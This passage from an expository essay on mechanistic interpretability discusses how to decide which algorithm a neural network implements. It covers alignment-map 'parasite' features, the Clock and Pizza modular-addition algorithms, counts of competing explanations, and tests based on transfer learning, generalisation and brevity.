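We can reproduce the effect with simple numbers. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let s be negative when the model will write "is" and positive when it will write "are". Both nouns are singular, so s = −1 for each. We apply an invertible linear map to get u = g and v = s − g. For "the man", u = −1 and v = 0. If we copy u = 1 from "the woman" and leave v alone, then s = u + v = 1, and the model writes "The man are". An analyst could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although nothing in the model uses g.

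*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The paper also reports such maps in real models, each made of a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the new coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, such a map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

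The other main case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for carrying the one. To test this, we can take 27 + 64 = 91 as the base and 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry, as the source. If the variable exists, copying it from the source to the base should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced these changes.

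Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed two random coordinates instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. This is strong evidence against the map but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as the paper acknowledges.

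Another check compared the positions of ordinary inputs with the model's behaviour at those positions. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs lay in separate regions, and moving an input into the other region changed the verb to match. For gender and for the carry, one direction separated the two kinds of input, but moving an input along a perpendicular direction changed the output.

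### Which kinds of likeness would block the theorem

Behavioural equivalence can't block the theorem, because the proof chooses every swapped state for its effect on the output. A similarity requirement might block it, but only if applied to the network's original activations. The proof requires each new coordinate to have a different value for every input, and there are infinitely many numbers between 0.99 and 1.01. We could therefore give every input with V = 1 a coordinate close to 1, and every input with V = 0 a coordinate close to 0. The map would then make the states in each group as similar as we like, even if the original activations were not.

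Requiring swapped states to stay close to states that the network enters on ordinary inputs doesn't help much. Suppose the algorithm predicts "yes" after a swap. We can take any input for which the network clearly answers "yes" and change the resulting activations by a tiny amount. The answer stays the same, and the map can use the new vector. So as long as the network gives each output on some input, every swapped state in the proof can be as close to an ordinary state as we like.

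Other requirements do restrict the choice of algorithm, at different costs:

| Requirement | Does it block the theorem? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped states are close in the original activations | Yes, for most algorithms | Excludes the intended algorithm in the hand-built network |
| Each variable has its own units | Yes | Excludes variables that appear only after a rotation |
| The map is linear | Yes | Excludes onion codes and still allows parasites |
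| The map is continuous | Not in practice | RevNets are continuous and matched random networks |
| Groups carry exactly the same information as the variable | Yes, if we apply it literally | Excludes any part that retains other details of the input |

A natural objection to the proof is that the coordinates fail Anderson and Piccinini's condition of equal information, since each one identifies the whole input and not just the value of V. But a coordinate that is always close to 0 or 1 meets the condition if we ignore small differences, as we had to for the drinks machine.

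Linear maps are the best of these options, because they keep the re-description simple and don't depend on which algorithm a researcher prefers. We can also exclude parasites by requiring that the direction separating the groups on ordinary inputs be the one along which the network's output changes. B₁ in the hand-built network passes, because h₁ + h₂ both separates "same" from "different" and determines how the next layer responds. The gender unit fails because later layers ignore it. Since this test requires states in one group to be alike in a respect that the network uses, it combines physical likeness with behaviour, and likeness no longer counts as independent evidence.

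## Networks that compute one function in different ways

Most of the states we have grouped so far belonged to a single network. Training can produce networks that have different weights but give the same answers. These networks might run different algorithms, or one algorithm in different forms. Rescaling or reordering a network's units leaves its steps unchanged, so networks that differ only in these ways are easy cases. Harder cases have come from networks trained on modular addition.

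In this task, a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. It assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible answer c and outputs the answer with the highest score.

### Adding angles: the Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds with p = 113. Grokking is a sudden jump to correct answers on new inputs, long after a network has memorised its training examples. Their network saw 30% of all pairs in training and learned to add the rest as well. The procedure they described, now usually called the Clock, has three steps:

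1. Turn each number into a point on a circle: a becomes (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Combine the two points by the identities cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Score each answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which equals cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

Here w is 2πk/p, and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

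On an ordinary clock, p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour is 30°. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, and the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). Step 2 gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, directly opposite on the circle, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, only just below the right answer. The trained network adds the scores from five frequencies, whose waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

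A sum of five such waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

### Averaging points: the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. The other had constant attention, which can only add them. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention seemed to continue differently:

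1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The result (x, y) equals cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point at the angle w(a + b)/2.
3. Compute α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.
4. Score each answer c by α cos wc + β sin wc, which is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

A ReLU network can easily compute absolute values, since |n| = max(0, n) + max(0, −n). Step 3 works because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so it doubles the half-angle from step 2. Zhong and colleagues give these formulas as a simple example, and they found a more complicated version of step 3 in real networks.

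For 10 + 3 on the ordinary clock, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which gives α = 0.18 and β = 0.09. The correct answer, 1, scores highest with 0.21, ahead of 0 with 0.18 and 2 with 0.17, but all the scores are much lower than the Clock's.

Two averages belong to the same sum if they lie in the same direction from the centre or in exactly opposite directions. Each sum therefore occupies two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

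### Same sum, different states

The pairs 0 + 1, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 all give 1 on the ordinary clock. Their internal states compare as follows:

| Pair | Clock, after step 2 | Pizza, after step 2 | Pizza, after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.93, 0.25) | (0.68, 0.35) |
| 10, 3 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.07) | (0.18, 0.09) |
| 6, 7 | (0.87, 0.50) | (−0.93, −0.25) | (0.68, 0.35) |

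In an exact Clock, pairs with the same sum share a single state, so the macrostate "the sum is 1" meets any similarity requirement. In the Pizza, the averages for 0 + 1 and 6 + 7, which have the same sum, lie on opposite sides of the disc, 1.93 apart. The average for 0 + 1 is only 0.26 from the average for 0 + 2, which has a different sum, so grouping by closeness fails at this step.

Taking absolute values brings opposite points together, but grouping states by distance still gives the wrong groups. After step 3, the state for 0 + 1 is 0.45 from the state for 0 + 2 but 0.56 from the state for 10 + 3, which belongs in its group. Grouping by direction works better because the states for 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 lie at exactly the same angle from the centre.

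The Pizza algorithm cannot add some pairs of numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the centre of the disc, but their sums are 8 and 10, so one microstate would have to belong to two macrostates.

With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still cause mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs), its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. The network with learned attention reached 100% with three circles.

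### The measurements that separated them

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to sort networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses match. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing a depends on b.

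Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the score's spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score.

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

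On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Both figures are needed because a good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated by the other. This follows from the formulas themselves, which differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The factor averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the formulas' squared correlation is (2/π)²/(1/2) = 8/π², or about 0.81.

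The Pizza and Clock types are not sharply separate. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, networks moved from Pizza to Clock, and some may have combined both. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged their numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

Both measurements use the scores rather than comparing hidden states directly, and the scores differ between the two networks even when the answers don't. So the networks are behaviourally equivalent as whole networks only if we count the chosen answer as the output and ignore how far its score exceeds the others. Zhong and colleagues treat the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the scores as the defining feature of the Pizza, rather than any particular circuit. They prove that a factor of cos((x − y)/2) appears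 in any symmetric sum of the sines and cosines of x and y.

Distance irrelevance still gives information about the states. If every later step received only an exact Clock state, those steps could not distinguish pairs with the same sum, so the score could not depend on a − b. A score that does depend on a − b therefore rules out an exact Clock, without any measure of similarity. Merged states ruled out the rival pairing in the hand-built network in much the same way.

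### One algorithm after all?

In 2023 the Clock and the Pizza looked like clear evidence that networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. Two 2025 papers that share several authors dispute this at different levels of detail.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both procedures are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately, since 3 and 4 share no factors other than 1. For 10 + 3, the remainders add to 1 + 0 = 1 modulo 3, and to 2 + 3 = 5 modulo 4, which reduces to 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 in both cases is 1, so 10 + 3 equals 1 modulo 12.

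A prime such as 59 has no factors except 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead, sets of numbers that lie near one another on the circle for a given frequency. For p = 59 and frequency 17, adding 7 moves a number to the next place on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. So 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours. A hidden unit with that frequency is active only for a stretch of neighbouring numbers. Units with other frequencies are active for other stretches, and the right answer lies where the stretches overlap.

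They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. Suppose the frequencies are chosen at random and we want a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Their formula then gives 5 frequencies for p = 59 and 9 for p = 5,900. In experiments, they could replace the first-layer units of many networks with simple waves without reducing accuracy.

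At this level, the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs for breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all the nearest ones first. One program might store the points in a queue and the other in a linked list. They accept that the underlying circuits can be very different.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that even that difference does not exist. They examined the total inputs to first-layer units, before the ReLU, in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released. For each frequency, these totals formed nearly the same disc in both networks, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

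The shape follows from the form of the units. A typical unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where the shift φ is the same for both numbers. This equals

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb),

so the unit responds only to the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's average. If the two shifts were independent, the totals would instead fill the surface of a doughnut, or torus, with a separate place for every pair of numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that shape in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. The disc is a flattened version of it.

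They repeated the comparison on hundreds of trained networks. The distributions of shifts in the two kinds of transformer were very close, though statistically distinguishable. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

This is strong evidence that attention in the "Clock" network does not add the angles before the first layer, but it is less decisive about the later steps. Nanda and colleagues found the Clock's sums after the ReLU, along the directions that the output weights read. Applying a ReLU to a sum of waves produces products of waves, so a layer could start from the Pizza's average and end near the Clock's sum. The two networks would then differ in degree, according to how completely they remove the factor that depends on a − b.

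### How finely to tell algorithms apart

Part of the dispute is about the networks. Researchers can measure whether the states before the ReLU form a disc and whether the scores vary with a − b without first defining "algorithm". Both sides can accept these measurements and still disagree about whether a difference in the scores means the algorithms differ. Similarly, breadth-first search with a queue and with a linked list differ in their detailed steps, and a programmer may have good reasons to count them as one algorithm or two.

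A coarse description of an algorithm is useful only if it rules out some other ways of computing the same function. "Find the remainder of a + b" covers every network that solves the task, so it describes only the function. Describing the algorithm as the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem rules out some methods, such as using a lookup table or carrying digits.

Approximate cosets also rely on similarity, since McCracken and colleagues call their members "behaviorally similar". Similarity here is the number of steps between two numbers on a circle, where the network's learned frequency sets the order of the numbers. Because the order comes from the network, this measure is less arbitrary than one a researcher picks to suit a particular grouping. However, it compares the numbers a unit responds to rather than whole internal states, and pairs of numbers with the same sum can still be far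 apart in the Pizza algorithm's disc.

In modular multiplication, the order in which the numbers are listed can hide or reveal an algorithm shared with modular addition. Networks that learned multiplication seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a different method from the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to analysing the numbers in their ordinary order. They can instead be listed as successive powers of one number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their positions in that list, 2 + 4 = 6, and read off the sixth entry, 1. With the numbers in this order, multiplication becomes addition, and the network's embeddings contain only a few frequencies. An unrestricted alignment map could also have produced a match, but this reordering follows a single rule from the arithmetic of the task.

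### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that passed the usual tests for a fixed network and level of description. Their networks were small enough to search extensively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tested two strategies:

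- Find a circuit, then interpret it. A circuit is a subset of the units and connections, and it passes if it gives all the right answers with everything else removed. The researchers then read each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in every way that fits its activations and those of the units before it.
- Choose an algorithm, then locate it. The researchers look for groups of units that match the algorithm's variables, and a match passes if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

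For the XOR network, the circuit strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms, although 56 logical formulas of suitable depth compute XOR. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 perfect minimal mappings.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone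 contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism, each copy may work alone, and both circuits exist. The conflict is harder to dismiss when two explanations interpret the same units differently.

A small network can be read as more than one logic circuit. Suppose two hidden units, u and v, both compute x₁ + x₂, and a third, z, computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The output (u + v)/2 − 2z is then XOR. On ordinary inputs u is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we put the cut-off between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we put it between 1 and 2, as with Shagrir's voltages. The same applies to v. We can read both units as OR, or either one as OR and the other as AND, and in all three cases the gates' values determine the right output.

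Distance doesn't help choose between the two readings of u, because 1 is equally far from 0 and 2. Both readings fail if grouped values must have the same effect on the output while v and z stay fixed, since raising u from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 to the output.

Méloux and colleagues did not apply a similarity requirement to their results. The estimates below are this report's inferences from the tests the explanations had to pass.

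| Requirement for grouped activations | Gate readings of circuits | Algorithms located by swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Close together | Many would survive, because a middle value can join either side | Many would survive |
| A simple cut-off separates the groups | Nearly all would survive | Most would survive |
| The same information as the variable | Few would survive, because most readings merge distinguishable values | Few would survive |
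| The same effect on the next layer | Many would fail, as both readings of u do | Some would fail |
| The same effect on the answer | Some would fail, because nobody swapped their activations | All would survive, since a perfect IIA already requires it |

Real networks rarely meet the requirements that leave few explanations exactly, so these requirements could exclude every algorithm simpler than the network itself. More lenient requirements don't resolve the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would resolve it either, since one explanation may use only one more unit than another. They suggest that we might not need a unique explanation if we want to predict or control the network.

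### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva ask the narrower question of whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the networks that share an interpretation, so the researchers generate samples. They alter parts of each network that its behaviour doesn't depend on, which gives variants with the same interpretation. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear map can turn each one's activations into the other's. In each round of the test, they check whether each of two networks is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

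The networks' congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|, where s is the number of "yes" answers in n rounds of two answers each. If 190 of the 200 answers in 100 rounds are "yes", congruity is 0.1, and the networks are easy to tell apart. If 110 are "yes", congruity is 0.9, and a network's own variants are hardly closer to it than the other network is.

This design addresses some of the earlier problems. A linear map can undo rescaling and reordering. Changes in idle parts affect the variants too, so they count as normal variation rather than as evidence of a different algorithm.

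Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each integer from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

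The figure of 0.43 is relevant to how finely we should distinguish algorithms. The four sorting solutions are not clearly the same, but they differ less than sorting and counting do. Sun and Toneva suggest treating congruity as a matter of degree.

They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models on sentences like the one in which Juana should receive the mango. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for these sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share a design and training data, which could itself make their activations similar.

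A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word or symbol with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all symbols. It was higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend mainly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

The method is limited because researchers can make variants only if they already know which parts of a network matter for the task. The results also depend on the chosen level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only when that level leaves little room for networks to differ. If every alignment map is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies and the comparison becomes uninformative. Linear maps, however, may miss nonlinear similarities.

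We can apply the linear measure to the ideal forms of the Clock and the Pizza. Before the Pizza takes absolute values, a linear map from its averages to the Clock's sums explains none of the variance, because the averages for each sum cancel out. After that step, a linear map explains about 81%, by the same calculation as for the scores. The measured similarity therefore depends on which step we compare. It can also depend on the direction of the map. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but none can recover the torus from the disc, so networks with these first layers belong together if we require a map in only one direction, but not if we require both.

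Two networks' weights can therefore produce the same answer for every pair of numbers but differ in how far the answer's score exceeds the others, and in the layer at which pairs with the same sum come to have similar states. Comparing states can identify that layer, and can show whether a layer has lost information that a proposed algorithm needs. We still have to choose which layer to compare, whether the map must work both ways, and how much variance is enough, and the number of algorithms we find depends on those choices.

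## Learning, generalisation and brevity as rival tests

Comparing activations involves so many choices that some researchers have instead looked for evidence in how quickly a network learns something new, how it handles unfamiliar inputs, or how short a description of what it does can be. Others doubt that most networks implement an algorithm at all.

### How quickly a network learns something else

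People who play badminton learn tennis faster than people who don't, presumably because they can reuse some of what they know. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman reasoned similarly that animals had learned a map of a maze by wandering around it, because they later learned routes through it faster. Morrison turns this kind of evidence into a definition, under which a network's algorithm depends on how quickly the network learns other mappings. He compares the numbers in an algorithm to knobs inside the network, and the more knobs need to change during training, the longer training takes.

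For a network that has learned 2x + 2, he compares how quickly it learns 4x + 2 and 4x + 4:

| What the network implements | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Double, then add two | One: quadruple instead of doubling | Two: quadruple, and add four |
| Add one, then double | Two: add a half, and quadruple | One: quadruple instead of doubling |
| Four memorised answers | Four | Four |

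(Morrison's abstract gives the four outputs of 4x + 4 as 8, 12, 16 and 18, but the last should be 20.)

Morrison trained two networks with layers of 1, 8, 4, 8 and 1 units that differed only in their starting weights, then retrained both on several pairs of linear mappings. The first network learned faster when the constant grew with the slope, as in 4x + 4 and 8x + 8, and the second when the constant stayed at 2. Morrison concludes that the first does not implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the reverse holds for the second.

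Two networks are a very small sample, and the abstract is inconsistent about which mappings he used. The fuller paper, *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, is clearer. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters trained 100 networks of the same design on inputs from −50 to 50, then retrained each one on six pairs of mappings, with slopes of 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20. They counted a network as learning one mapping faster if its error on that mapping was lower in more than 60% of the batches in the first pass through the data. If at least five of the six pairs favoured the same algorithm, they attributed that algorithm to the network.

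They attributed 2x + 2 to 13 networks, 2(x + 1) to 54, and neither to the other 33. If each pair were a coin toss, only about 22 networks in 100 would be assigned an algorithm, and they calculate that the chance of 67 or more is below one in ten trillion. But the pairs are not independent, because every pair is a choice between keeping the constant at 2 and scaling it with the slope. A network that favours one option in the first pair will probably favour it in the rest, whatever the reason. The result is good evidence that the networks differ consistently in how they learn, but weaker evidence that they use two algorithms.

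The usual methods did not recover these categories well. The networks' errors did not predict them, even on inputs far outside the training range, and similarities between activations or weights reflected them only weakly. A linear probe recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every hidden layer, as expected, since both are linear functions of the input. Morrison and colleagues also trained decoders to predict a network's category from its 101 weights and constants. The best result was 65% accuracy, compared with about 54% for always guessing 2(x + 1). This failure is weak evidence, because each decoder had only 80 networks to learn from. The information must be in the weights, since they determine how a network learns for a given learning rule and new data.

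In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network’s algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) report a similar result for networks that classify pictures of ellipses. Some seemed to use separate detectors for area and circularity, and others a joint detector for both. Again, the usual analyses of activations and weights did not reveal the difference.

### Learning rules and the scale of the weights

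The test relies on the fact that two weight settings with exactly the same function can behave differently under further training, as Furman points out in an online discussion of deep learning. Their error on a new task is the same, but their gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, can differ. Furman places an "effective program" between the weights and the function, and compares it to the circuit an engineer sets up on a reprogrammable chip. He admits it is not obvious how to make this notion precise.

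Different gradients don't have to mean different algorithms, though. Here are two rescaled versions of network A, which adds one and then doubles:

- Version 1: h = max(0, 10x + 10), and the output is h/5.
- Version 2: h = max(0, 0.1x + 0.1), and the output is 20h.

In both versions, the hidden unit's value is a multiple of x + 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the output depends on it. For the input 3, the outgoing weight accounts for 99.9% of the first small change in version 1's output. Changing only that weight always gives a multiple of x + 1, so version 1 learns 4x + 4 quickly but takes much longer to learn 4x + 2.

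In version 2, the incoming weight accounts for about 90% of the change and the constant added to it for about 10%, so training can set the slope and the constant separately. Version 2 learns 4x + 2 sooner, because that function is closer to what it already computes on inputs such as 1 to 4. By Morrison's test, version 1 implements 2(x + 1) and version 2 implements 2x + 2, although we made both by rescaling the same unit. Random starting weights rarely differ this much in scale, so the problem may be small in his experiments, but a definition has to cover these networks too.

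Counting adjustable parameters is also complicated, because the number of changes to the algorithm doesn't always match the number of changes to the network. If we double the outgoing weight of network A, it computes 4x + 4. If we double the incoming weight instead, it computes 2(2x + 1), which is 4x + 2. Each mapping requires changing only one weight.

Morrison accepts that a network's algorithm depends on its learning rule and training data, and argues that this is less objectionable than it first appears. He could give the same reply here, since a learning rule that corrected for each unit's scale would treat the two versions alike. But then, although a finished network's weights already determine every step from input to output, we can't say which algorithm it implements until we choose a rule for retraining it, even if nobody ever will.

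Morrison and colleagues also describe a network they built by hand so that the learning test and the search for corresponding parts lead to different conclusions about which algorithm it implements. If the parts determine the algorithm, learning speed is fallible evidence of it. They consider the alternative that learning speed itself determines the algorithm, in which case the learning test can't be wrong about this network, but nothing independent can confirm its result.

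The learning test doesn't group activation states, so it needs no similarity requirement for them, but it does depend on physical similarity between a network's present weights and the weights that would compute the new mapping. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) use similarity between weights more directly in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They start with a network whose weights exactly implement a known method for describing textures, then train it on real images while limiting how much the weights can change. They argue that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation.

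Distance between weights is an unreliable guide to this. In the hand-built network that compares two pairs of items, changing both weights of −0.99 to −1 makes every answer "yes" but moves the weights by only 0.014. Rescaling the first hidden unit by a factor of 10 changes no output but moves them by 12.8. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee that gets tighter as the permitted distance shrinks, provided the network is stable under small changes to its weights. But the guarantee concerns the gap between errors on training images and on new ones, so it doesn't show that the interpretation survives.

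### Predicting answers to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues treat what a network implements and which implemented algorithm explains its behaviour as separate questions. They think a good explanation should predict unobserved behaviour, because researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and often want to know how it will respond to further training, and because most tasks have no complete definition. They therefore want an explanation to predict learning speed, among other things, although they don't make learning speed part of implementation.

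They give the example of a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two results agree. If the child uses this algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the algorithm described, at best, what the child did with faces.

We can use the same reasoning to decide between rival claims about the hand-built network. The intended algorithm and its rival give different outputs on the input 0, 1, 0, 2. The network outputs "yes", as the intended algorithm does.

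Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar input would be correct. Their main method has four steps:

1. Take an algorithm that earlier studies have proposed and tested for the task, and use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds its key variable.
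2. Run the model on the new input and record that part.
3. Insert the recorded values while the model processes several familiar inputs.
4. Measure how strongly the model now gives the answer that it gave to the new input. A strong response counts as evidence that the answer is correct.

One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two other prices. Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign. These changes made the models less accurate, although a model that compares the numbers should still be right.

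Across five tasks, they compared their methods with the models' own confidence scores and with probes chosen without regard to what the activations cause. Their methods were about as good as confidence scores or slightly better on familiar kinds of input, and clearly better on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar inputs, the method above improved average AUROC, a measure of how well right answers are ranked above wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods.

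This is good evidence that finding a variable the model uses helps to predict its mistakes, but weaker evidence that the model implements a particular algorithm, because Huang and colleagues did not compare rival algorithms for the same task. Step 4 uses the model's own answer as its target, so any algorithm that placed the same variable in the same activations would do equally well. Huang and colleagues also note that a high score can simply mean that the link between input and answer holds when the background changes.

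New inputs can't distinguish two algorithms that agree on every input, such as 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1). Of the things Geiger and colleagues want an explanation to predict, only the effects of further training could distinguish these two.

Generalisation helps explain why physical likeness seemed important. A network can handle a new input correctly only if its later layers already treat the resulting activations in the right way. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the proposed states are too "foreign" to how the system works. A list that assigns each known state to a group has no entry for a new state. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps rather than simple lists, but these also did badly when people in the test sentences had unfamiliar names.

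A rule that groups states by what the next layer responds to can cover new states. In the hand-built network, the second pair in 0, 1, 0, 2 gives the two units the activations (0, 2), which no input of 0s and 1s produces. The sum of the activations is above zero, so the rule still correctly classifies the pair as different. Assigning each new state to the group of the nearest known state also works here, because (0, 2) is nearest to the "different" state (0, 1). But this method fails for a pair such as 0 and 0.1, whose activations (0, 0.1) are nearest to the "same" state (0, 0), although the network treats the pair as different. The need to generalise therefore gives more support to grouping states by a property that later layers use than to grouping them by distance.

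Huang and colleagues' second method, value probing, also relies on similarity. It finds the boundaries between a variable's values in the activations and measures where a new input's activations fall relative to them. An answer is more likely to be correct if those activations lie well inside the region for one value.

### Short descriptions

Generalisation is closely related to brevity. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks generalise by using regularities in their training data, and that regularities make a shorter description possible. They don't think a short description is enough, because compressing a file doesn't obviously make its contents easier to understand. They also want the intermediate values in an explanation to match the network's activations closely at every layer. This similarity requirement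 again has the problem of scale, because an explanation that gives x + 1 matches the hidden unit of network A exactly but doesn't match the hidden unit of either rescaled version.

Seiller (2026) precisely defines brevity in *Mathematical Informatics*. He defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of control states connected by arrows, each labelled with an operation such as "subtract y from x". A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each arrow with a smaller program for its operation.

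One program can implement several algorithms in this sense. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly taking the remainder of a division. A program that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction implements both this general method and a more specific one that includes the subtractions. A program that finds remainders another way implements the general method but not the specific one.

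The full list of a network's weight matrices can also count as an algorithm under this definition. Seiller thinks that such a description isn't informative, so he adds a condition. Let f be a function that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n approaches zero as n increases. A program P has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A for which

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)).

If f(n) is √n, for example, a program of a million symbols needs an algorithm of at most a thousand.

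Seiller then uses a counting argument to claim that the proportion of programs with succinct algorithms tends to zero as programs get longer. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits but fewer than 2¹¹ strings of ten digits or fewer, so short descriptions can identify only a tiny fraction of the long strings. He concludes that we should not expect generic weight settings, those with no special structure, to have succinct algorithms.

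The counting argument works only if each short algorithm corresponds to only one program, but Seiller's definition of implementation allows many. For example, a diagram can have a single arrow that means "do the whole task". Any program implements this diagram, because we can replace the arrow with that program. The diagram stays the same size however long the program is, so every sufficiently long program would have a succinct algorithm.

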